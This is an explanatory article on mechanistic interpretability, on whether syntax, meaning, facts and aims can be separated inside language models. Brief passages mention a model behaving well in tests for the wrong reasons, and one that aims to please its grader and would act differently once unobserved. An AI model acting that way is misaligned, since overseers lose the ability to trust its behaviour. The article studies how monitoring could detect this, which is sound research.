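# Separating syntax, meaning, facts and intentions inside a large language model

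## What it means to separate capabilities inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers start with random weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes), run a very large body of text through the network, and adjust the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. A network that predicts well learns the grammar of the languages in the text, the meanings of words, facts about the world, and ways of acting that serve a goal. All of this is stored in the same weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have been trying to separate these capabilities.

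### From text to a prediction

Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, to which every layer of the network adds its output. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

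Each layer has two halves. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what their streams contain, and adds the result to the token's own stream. Several attention heads do this side by side. The feed-forward half, often called an MLP, works on one token at a time. It spreads the stream over a larger number of units, typically four times as many, passes each unit through a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

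$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Training compares those probabilities with the real text. The loss at each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct next token. The loss is about 0.69 if $p$ was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The formula is the same whether the token depended on grammatical agreement or on the location of a city, and each error can change any weight that contributed to it. No term in the loss rewards storing grammar and geography in separate places.

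The architecture does not assign each capability a location either. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate should have a special role. In practice some do, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, which rescales each coordinate separately. This side effect of the optimiser gives no reason to expect a coordinate for grammar.

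Researchers saw decades ago that a neural network can use the same units for different tasks. *Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition* (1994) describes a small network that had to identify both the root of a word and its inflection. Ordinary training tended to make every hidden unit contribute to both tasks, and the tasks interfered with each other less when each had its own hidden layer. Separation is still possible in a transformer, because each attention head works with a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

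### Grammar, meaning, facts and aims

Suppose a rental company's chat assistant writes, "The keys to our flat near the Eiffel Tower are waiting for you in Paris, so book tonight."

Grammar covers the form of the sentence, such as the verb "are", which agrees with the plural "keys" even though the nearest noun, "Tower", is singular. Meaning covers what the words convey. Here "keys" are the kind that open a door, not piano keys, and "book" means "reserve". The fact involved is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" would make the sentence false but leave it grammatical. The aim is to get the reader to make a booking, and the same model would have ended the sentence differently under other instructions.

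The borders between these capabilities are less tidy than the example suggests. Word meaning could be grouped with grammar or with knowledge. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that groups it with syntax as part of formal competence (getting the form of language right), separate from reasoning and recalling knowledge. That keys open doors could be part of the meaning of "key" or a fact about the world. Some apparent facts are also little more than common word sequences. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that the most direct path through a transformer, from the input token to the output with no layer in between, can affect only the statistics of word pairs, and that it often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". A model can therefore complete that name without using anything we would call knowledge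 of a president.

Intentions are the hardest category to delimit. To continue a story in which a woman wants her brother to miss his train, a model needs some representation of her intention, but the model doesn't have to share it. The rental advertisement involves both the company's wish for a booking, which the text expresses, and whatever inside the network steers the output towards one. A researcher who finds "intent to deceive" in a model's activations may have found a representation of deception as a topic, rather than a motive to deceive.

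### Readable, separately changeable, or a submodel

People who say that a model "separates" two things can mean claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that one can read a property out of a representation. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. In the simplest kind, a researcher collects vectors $h$ for many sentences with singular and plural subjects, fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and predicts "plural" whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers, which is about right because a probe's reading does not show that the model uses the information.

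A stronger claim is that one can change the property without changing the rest, and testing it requires intervening in the model. Steering adds a direction to the representation. Ablation removes a unit, a direction or a larger component by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on a different input, and the researcher then measures which behaviour suffers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) repeats a known objection that ablation can put the network into states that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the part. Even a successful intervention may not reveal the whole representation. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that increases or decreases a model's refusals need not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusing.

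The strongest claim is that part of the network carries the capability and works as a submodel. The proposed part is usually a circuit, a small subgraph of attention heads, feed-forward blocks or finer pieces. Two checks are standard. Removing the circuit should ruin the model's performance on the task (necessity), and running the circuit with the rest of the network switched off should reproduce the model's behaviour on the task (sufficiency). Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces that behaviour.

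Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this is not enough, because a part that every task needs would pass the necessity check for each of them. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and measured how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when another task's is. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another, so these circuits were mostly shared across tasks. Circuits made of individual feed-forward neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from example to example. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

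The comparison across tasks is a version of an older test, the double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function A and spares function B, while removing part B does the reverse. Both results are needed. If a lesion destroyed a model's recall of facts and left its grammar intact, grammar might simply be an easier task that survives any damage. A second lesion with the opposite result rules that out. Neuropsychologists have long used such patterns in patients to infer the parts of the mind. As *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* spells out, this inference assumes that the mind has discrete components and that injury sometimes damages one and leaves the others whole. With a neural network, the experimenter can at least choose the injury, but it is difficult to know which parts to remove.

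### Two functions on two neurons

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Let $g$ be +1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Let $c$ be +1 if the landmark in the sentence is in Paris and −1 if it is in Rome. Training happens to produce these neurons:

$$n_1 = g - c, \qquad n_2 = g + c$$

Later layers recover both values exactly, since $g = (n_1 + n_2)/2$ and $c = (n_2 - n_1)/2$. They use $g$ to choose between "is" and "are", and $c$ to choose between "Paris" and "Rome". In the plane of the two neurons, number lies along the direction (1, 1) and city along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, and each is 45 degrees from the neuron axes. The last three columns of the table give the pair ($g$, $c$) that later layers recover after each removal.

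| Sentence | ($n_1$, $n_2$) | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 | Without direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, Paris | (0, 2) | (+1, +1) | (0, 0) | (0, +1) |
| plural, Rome | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (+1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| singular, Paris | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, +1) | (0, +1) |
| singular, Rome | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Removing either neuron erases both values in two of the four cases. If the network guesses in those cases, its accuracy on grammatical number and on city falls from 100% to 75%. An experimenter who removed only neurons would conclude that the two functions rely on the same components. Removing the direction (1, 1), by subtracting each vector's component along it, lowers accuracy on number to 50% and leaves accuracy on city at 100%. Removing (−1, 1) has the opposite effect, which completes the double dissociation.

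Researchers call these neurons mixed, or polysemantic. Neuron 1 is positive for "plural and Rome" and negative for "singular and Paris", a pairing no one would have thought to look for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the axes set by the architecture need not match the directions learned in training.

The labels made this easy. Exactly one of the two neurons is active for each sentence in the table, so someone who didn't know about number and city and looked for the sparsest description of the vectors would wrongly choose the neurons. An impossibility theorem in this area shows that data alone do not determine the right axes without further assumptions.

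Something close to the toy case happens in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science and chose two unrelated ones to compare. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for a double dissociation between these tasks in single units, in subspaces found by a rotation, and in subspaces found by a more general linear map, whose axes need not be at right angles. Their score rewards damage to one task and penalises damage to the other. In networks with tanh units (a smooth function that levels off at both ends), the score was 0.00 for single units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map. Networks with a different activation function, softplus, already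 scored 0.59 on single units, so the mixing depends on details of the network's design.

In the paper's abstract, Saha and colleagues make the same claim about syntax and meaning in language models, but their experiments don't establish it. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its grammar and whether those in the other shared its meaning. They did not ablate anything in the language models, so the results are evidence that both can be read out but don't show that either works alone.

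Single neurons are sometimes useful units for separating capabilities. In six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues disabled the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for a task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This may be partly because they looked at feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so a rotation there would change what the network computes, which is some reason to expect features to line up with units. There is no such reason in the residual stream.

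### More features than dimensions

The toy network had as many neurons as functions, and a rotation separated the functions. Separation is harder when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

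Rarity matters because features that share dimensions can interfere when they occur together. If five features are represented by directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A nonlinear function that cuts off negative and small positive values removes these errors. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a higher reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network's output is wrong. If each feature occurs independently in a tenth of inputs, any given pair occurs together in only one input out of a hundred, which makes the errors tolerable.

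Superposition limits how cleanly a feature can be removed. In the two-dimensional pentagon, deleting one feature's direction leaves a single line to hold the other four features. The damage is usually smaller in large spaces, which have room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles. Deleting a direction whose cosine with another feature is 0.1 lowers that feature's reading by only 1%. These small losses can still add up over many features, and no choice of axes eliminates them entirely.

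Researchers have not settled how far real language models work like this. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which mixed neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. The two-neuron network is an example. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Methods such as sparse autoencoders, which look for a large dictionary of feature directions, can find interpretable features whether or not superposition is present.

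### Why anyone wants the separation

Part of the motive for separating capabilities is scientific. A neural network is one of the few complicated systems in which researchers can record and alter every internal state, and it may have learned things its makers did not anticipate. Even a partial separation is useful for studying what it has learned.

Finding a fact with a probe is not enough for practical uses. Correcting an outdated fact requires changing it without changing related facts. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, can be removed cleanly only if the part of the model that carries it carries little else. Otherwise, the model will lose ordinary biology too. Barez and colleagues warn that many researchers assume that understanding a model will help make it safer, but few have tested this.

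Knowing what a model is trying to do is a different problem, because a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, and its outputs alone may not reveal them. A monitor might only need to read the model's internals, without changing them, but it would have to read the aim driving the output rather than one the text describes.

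## Why a unique separation is not guaranteed

Without labels like those in the two-neuron example, a researcher needs some general property that identifies the right axes. Independence is an obvious candidate. Whether a subject is plural has little to do with which city a landmark is in, so the right axes may be those along which the values vary independently. Machine-learning researchers call the search for such axes unsupervised disentangling and have mostly studied it on images, where the factors include an object's shape and position.

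### The impossibility theorem

Independence turns out not to be enough, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. They assume that the data come from hidden factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, which some process turns into an observation $x$, such as an image. There are at least two factors, they take continuous values, and they are independent, so their joint density is a product:

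$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. We could therefore treat $\hat z = f(z)$ as the hidden factors and change the process so that it first undoes $f$. Observations would have the same probabilities under both accounts, so no amount of data could distinguish them. A method that recovers $z$ perfectly would therefore fail if the true factors were $\hat z$.

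The simplest case has two Gaussian factors. Suppose hotel reviews vary in formality, $z_1$, and in how favourable they are, $z_2$, and each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of reviews is round and looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

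$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $z_2$ minus half the variance of $z_1$, which is 0. Since jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, the new variables are independent. The variables "formal and favourable" and "favourable but informal" therefore fit the reviews exactly as well as formality and favourability do. A review that is formal and neutral, at (1, 0) on the old axes, is at (0.71, −0.71) on the new ones.

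A plain rotation wouldn't work for every distribution. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the points fill a square, and rotating them produces a diamond, which is a different distribution. The proof therefore converts each factor separately into a standard normal variable, rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and then reverses the conversion. For example, the uniform factors (0.5, 0.84) correspond to the normal values (0, 1), which rotate to (0.71, 0.71) and convert back to (0.76, 0.76). Raising only the first factor to 0.84 gives (0.92, 0.50), so both new coordinates change.

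The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows any process for generating the data, while real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentangling methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings of each method mattered more than the choice of method, and without the true labels they found no way to tell which models had separated the factors well. None of these were language models, but the experiment shows that the ambiguity can cause trouble in practice.

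### What could single out one separation

Labels directly identify the intended separation, and pairs of examples can do nearly as much. Suppose a researcher has pairs of reviews that are equally favourable but differ in formality. On the rotated axes, the two reviews in each pair always differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which is the direction of formality. The researcher can find this direction without knowing how formal any review is.

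A second route comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to recover independent factors after an unknown nonlinear process has mixed them. Without further information, the problem generally has no unique solution. Researchers therefore add an observed auxiliary variable, such as the time or the type of example, that changes how the factors are distributed. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, describe a 2018 theorem of this kind, which shows that a sufficiently flexible learner can recover the true factors up to a linear map and a shift if the mixing is invertible.

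Data from several environments can also rule out alternative separations. Suppose both factors have variance 1 in newspaper reviews, but formality has variance 4 on an internet forum. The rotated variables are still independent in the newspaper reviews, but their covariance on the forum is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so requiring independence in both environments rules them out.

Sparsity also breaks the symmetry. If most factors are absent from most examples, the points lie close to the true axes and form a cross that only those axes line up with. This works only if the true factors are the sparse ones, which they weren't in the two-neuron network.

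A language model's training text probably contains some of this material. Translations and paraphrases are natural pairs, newspapers and forums are different environments, and most topics are absent from most passages. But the usual loss doesn't indicate which passages belong together or require anything inside the model to be independent or sparse. It does supply a label at every position, the next token, and a separate line of theory concerns how much that label determines.

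### Two models with the same predictions

The weights themselves cannot be unique. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights and leaves the function as it was. Roeder and colleagues asked instead whether the representation is unique. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that the model has computed for the text $x$ just before its last matrix, and $g(y)$ the vector that this matrix holds for the token $y$. The probability of $y$ is

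$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same length $M$, gives the same probabilities for every text. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens $a$ and $b$ is the same in both. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(g'(a) - g'(b)) \cdot f'(x) = (g(a) - g(b)) \cdot f(x)$$

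This is one linear equation. With $M$ pairs of tokens there are $M$ equations, and if the columns of the matrices $L'$ and $L$ are the differences for these pairs, then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. When both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L L'^{-1})^\top$$

and the same $A$ works for every text. The requirement that the matrices be invertible is the diversity condition. It needs at least $M + 1$ tokens, or 769 for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose vectors have 768 numbers.

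So two such models have the same last representation up to an invertible linear map. No stronger conclusion is possible, because multiplying every $f(x)$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and every $g(y)$ by $(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. In the two-neuron network, for instance, the mixed neurons are an invertible linear map of number and city, so a model whose last layer had one axis for each would make exactly the same predictions. The predictions don't determine the angles between directions either. The map that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into one of 45 degrees, so as far as the predictions go, it means little that two features are perpendicular.

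Many of the properties researchers look for still hold after the change. If a probe with direction $w$ detects plural subjects in $f'$, the direction $A^\top w$ detects them equally well in $f$. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) generalises this. One of its examples is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". The paper proves that two such vectors are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. This condition depends only on the predictions, so if one model has the property, every model that makes the same predictions has it too.

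Their theorem also drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have representations of different dimensions. Some directions in $f(x)$ may then have no effect on the token scores. Within the subspace that does affect the scores, the two models' representations still agree up to an invertible linear map. Outside it, they can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. A property that a probe reads from those other directions in one model may therefore be missing from the other.

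The assumptions are strong, since both models must give identical probabilities for all possible texts. Marconato and colleagues point out that trained models could be expected to agree this closely only if they could represent the true distribution of text, which the formula above cannot do exactly because it gives every sequence a probability above zero and some sequences never occur. Nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose predictions are close, as measured by KL divergence, but whose representations are very different and not linear maps of each other.

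Real models seem to behave better than that construction. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well a linear map could match the representations from each pair of models. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers. This fits the theory, although the four models differ in width and don't make the same predictions, so neither theorem strictly applies.

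Most attempts to separate capabilities work on the middle layers, which these theorems don't cover. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims that representations at any layer are nearly determined up to a rigid transformation. That would fix distances and angles but still allow rotations, which were enough to make formality and favourability interchangeable with mixtures of the two.

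### Many explanations of one small network

A researcher usually has one trained model with fixed weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model has a unique explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

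Méloux and colleagues tried two standard strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

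The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B" and combines them into "A or B, but not both". Another computes "A without B" and "B without A" and accepts either. To test whether a group of units holds an intermediate value such as "A or B", the experimenter replaces the units' activations with those they have on a different input. If the units hold that value, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's would if the same intermediate value were changed. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map their intermediate values onto the network.

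As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't identify a single explanation either.

Two circuits that differ by one connection count as two, so the 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms. The circuit test checks only whether a circuit is sufficient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard could help, one that requires an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out.

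It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, with a significant decline up to four gates, and a language model has to learn far more than four things. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three units each, so the search covered a small part of the network. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

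### Several mechanisms at once

The competing explanations of the XOR network all describe the same computation. A large model, however, may perform several computations that lead to the same answer. For example, it could complete "Barack" with "Obama" using both word-pair statistics and stored information about the president. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is typical, and that models use memorised passages and shallow heuristics alongside circuits that capture a general principle. If they are right, there may be no single "mechanism for geography", because the model could answer one question from a memorised phrase and a similar one by combining facts.

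Parallel mechanisms also interfere with the standard tests. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, removing just one doesn't change it, and an experimenter who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Even a mechanism that normally produces the answer by itself can look unnecessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

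Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty, and Hu and colleagues describe a case that suggests how to address it. When mice prepare a movement, neurons in both halves of a region of the motor cortex show activity that predicts it. This activity soon recovered after experimenters silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the mouse had to act. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone would have revealed. The equivalent for a language model is to remove parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

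One reply is that a separation can be useful without being unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar view of interpretability, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The differences between explanations may also matter less than what they share. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size, although the components that carried it out changed. They also cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features but similar subspaces.

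How well this reply works depends on the purpose of the separation. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens can accept any separation that lets them do so without damaging its knowledge of ordinary biology. Parallel mechanisms are a greater worry for them, because a second route to the same knowledge might remain. Someone who wants to know a model's aims has more reason to care about uniqueness. The explanation that a model is trying to help the user and the explanation that it is trying to please whoever is grading it might both fit everything the model has done so far, but predict different behaviour once nobody is grading.

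## Syntax and meaning in sentence representations

It is easy to write sentences that share a grammatical structure but not a meaning, or a meaning but not a structure. Syntax and meaning are therefore a good first case, since matched pairs can single out directions that raw text leaves open. Early work looked for syntax alone. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's word vectors contain the whole parse tree of a sentence, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. Their structural probe learns a single matrix $B$ such that the squared distance

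$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^\top (B(h_i - h_j))$$

between the vectors of two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. In "The keys to our flat near the Eiffel Tower are waiting", the words "Tower" and "are" stand side by side, but six links separate them in the tree. Only two separate "keys" from "are", which is why the verb is plural.

In one layer of BERT-large, a model that learned to fill in missing words, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links in a set of newspaper sentences. Linking each word to the next one would recover 48.9%, and a probe on a network with a random, untrained layer recovered 59.8%. The matrix needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, out of the original 1,024, so the tree takes up a fairly small subspace. Hewitt and Manning changed nothing inside the model, so their result shows that a probe can read the tree but doesn't show whether BERT uses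 it.

Other researchers used probes to find the layers at which each kind of information becomes available. In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick described BERT as rediscovering the classical language-processing pipeline, which first parses a sentence and then works out its meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) describes this order as the emerging consensus about language models.

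Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, split GPT-2's vectors into syntax and meaning. They averaged the vectors over sentences with the same structure, took the average as the syntactic part, and treated the remainder as meaning. They then compared both parts with brain scans of 345 people listening to speech, and found that syntax and meaning matched activity in a shared, widely distributed set of regions. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* (2023) reports a similar overlap for models trained on syntactic or semantic features alone. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so we can't infer from this overlap whether syntax and meaning are separable inside the language model.

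### One sentence, step by step

Treating the remainder as meaning is crude, because the remainder also includes everything else in the vector. Acevedo and colleagues therefore built a separate average for meaning. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences. The chatbot Gemini wrote the sentences, which are six to ten words long (for example, "We must carefully observe the rules").

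The original sentence's structure is its sequence of parts of speech: pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. "We can barely see the stars" is a syntactic twin, with the same sequence and an unrelated meaning. "The rules must be followed with care" is a paraphrase, with the same meaning and a different structure. The whole set has 96 such part-of-speech templates, with about 22 sentences each on average. Each sentence also has translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

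The researchers ran all of these through the model and recorded the vectors at every layer. To get one vector per sentence, they took the vectors of the last few tokens and either joined them end to end, which preserves word order, or averaged them, which largely discards it. The syntactic centroid $S$ of our sentence is the average vector of other sentences with the same template. These are about stars, tasks and newcomers, so averaging should roughly cancel their meanings and leave the structure. The semantic centroid $T$ is the average vector of the six translations, which have the same meaning in different words and grammars. Neither average includes the sentence itself or its paraphrase.

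To remove the structure from the sentence's vector $X$, they subtract the part of $X$ that lies along $S$:

$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with $X = (3, 1)$ and $S = (2, 2)$. Then $X \cdot S = 8$ and $|S|^2 = 8$, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to $S$. Removing meaning works the same way, with $T$ in place of $S$. Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake because $X$ contains almost none of it in the early layers, so the subtraction would give a sentence and its paraphrase a new component in common. Acevedo and colleagues tried this with a Spanish translation and found that it made the pairs look much more alike.

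They measure similarity by comparing neighbourhoods. Take the original sentence closest to ours, and call it sentence $j$. Now start from the twin of our sentence and rank all the other twins by distance. If the twin of $j$ comes near the top, the two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement. Averaging this rank over all $N$ sentences, in both directions, gives

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\bar r_{A \to B} + \bar r_{B \to A}}{N}$$

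where $A$ is the set of originals and $B$ the set of twins (or paraphrases). Unrelated sets have average ranks of about $N/2$ and score 0, while identical arrangements score almost 1. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300. That is far better than chance, but the closest sentence in one set is often not the closest in the other.

### Layers and removals

Sentences and their twins are similar at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, with similarity scores above 0.7 when the vectors preserve word order and above 0.4 when they don't. Sentences and their paraphrases start out dissimilar, become similar in the central layers and remain so until the last one. This supports only half of the pipeline, because meaning appears later than syntax but syntax does not fade when meaning appears.

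Two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave broadly the same results. But in Gemma, the similarity of paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dropped to a low point not seen in the other two models. Syntax also came before meaning during training. In Pythia-6.9b, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, the syntactic centroids soon accounted for up to half of the squared length of the sentence vectors. The share of the semantic centroids grew later and more gradually.

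Removing a sentence's syntactic centroid took away much of its similarity to its twin. Removing its semantic centroid took away much of its similarity to its paraphrase, mostly in the middle layers. Because any deletion might reduce similarity, Acevedo and colleagues repeated the procedure with centroids from a different, randomly chosen template or sentence. This generally had a smaller effect, but in the middle layers, with word order preserved, removing the wrong template's centroid also had a strong effect. They don't explain this result, which weakens the evidence that the removal targets one particular structure in those layers.

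Acevedo and colleagues also removed one kind of information and measured the effect on the other. Removing meaning hardly changed the similarity between syntactic twins, but removing syntax significantly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, although by less than removing meaning did. They suggest that a sentence's structure can survive without its content, whereas deleting the structure may also delete information that the meaning depends on, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. They consider this asymmetry compatible with the view, long held by linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, that syntax is an autonomous part of language. Functionalists instead regard syntax as entangled with meaning.

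Their second test makes the asymmetry less convincing. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template from its vector, and checked how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among the three closest sentences in the whole set. Each cell below lists template accuracy, then paraphrase recall. Each figure is the best that any layer achieved.

| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
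|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85%, 85% | 82%, 91% | 86%, 55% |
| its semantic centroid | 85%, 66% | 82%, 66% | 86%, 42% |
| its syntactic centroid | 10%, 90% | 1%, 92% | 1%, 64% |
| a random semantic centroid | 85%, 83% | 82%, 88% | 85%, 53% |
| a random syntactic centroid | 81%, 85% | 79%, 90% | 78%, 54% |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find in all three models. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller gains could be noise, but there is no sign of damage to meaning. A gain would make sense, because a paraphrase has a different structure from the original, so structural information makes the two harder to match.

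The neighbourhood measure may have fallen for a reason unrelated to meaning. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and it could have rephrased sentences with the same template in the same way, for example by turning both "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks" into passives. Originals that are close because of their structure would then have paraphrases that are close for the same reason. Removing the syntactic centroid would destroy this match and lower the "meaning" score even if the meaning remained intact. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it.

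The table also overstates the removal of syntax. The classifier was trained on intact vectors, and the procedure uses each sentence's correct template to choose which direction to delete. If the classifier identifies a template by its typical direction, deleting that direction will give the correct answer an unusually low score even when other traces of the structure survive. A fairer test would delete all 96 template directions from every sentence and train a new classifier on what remains.

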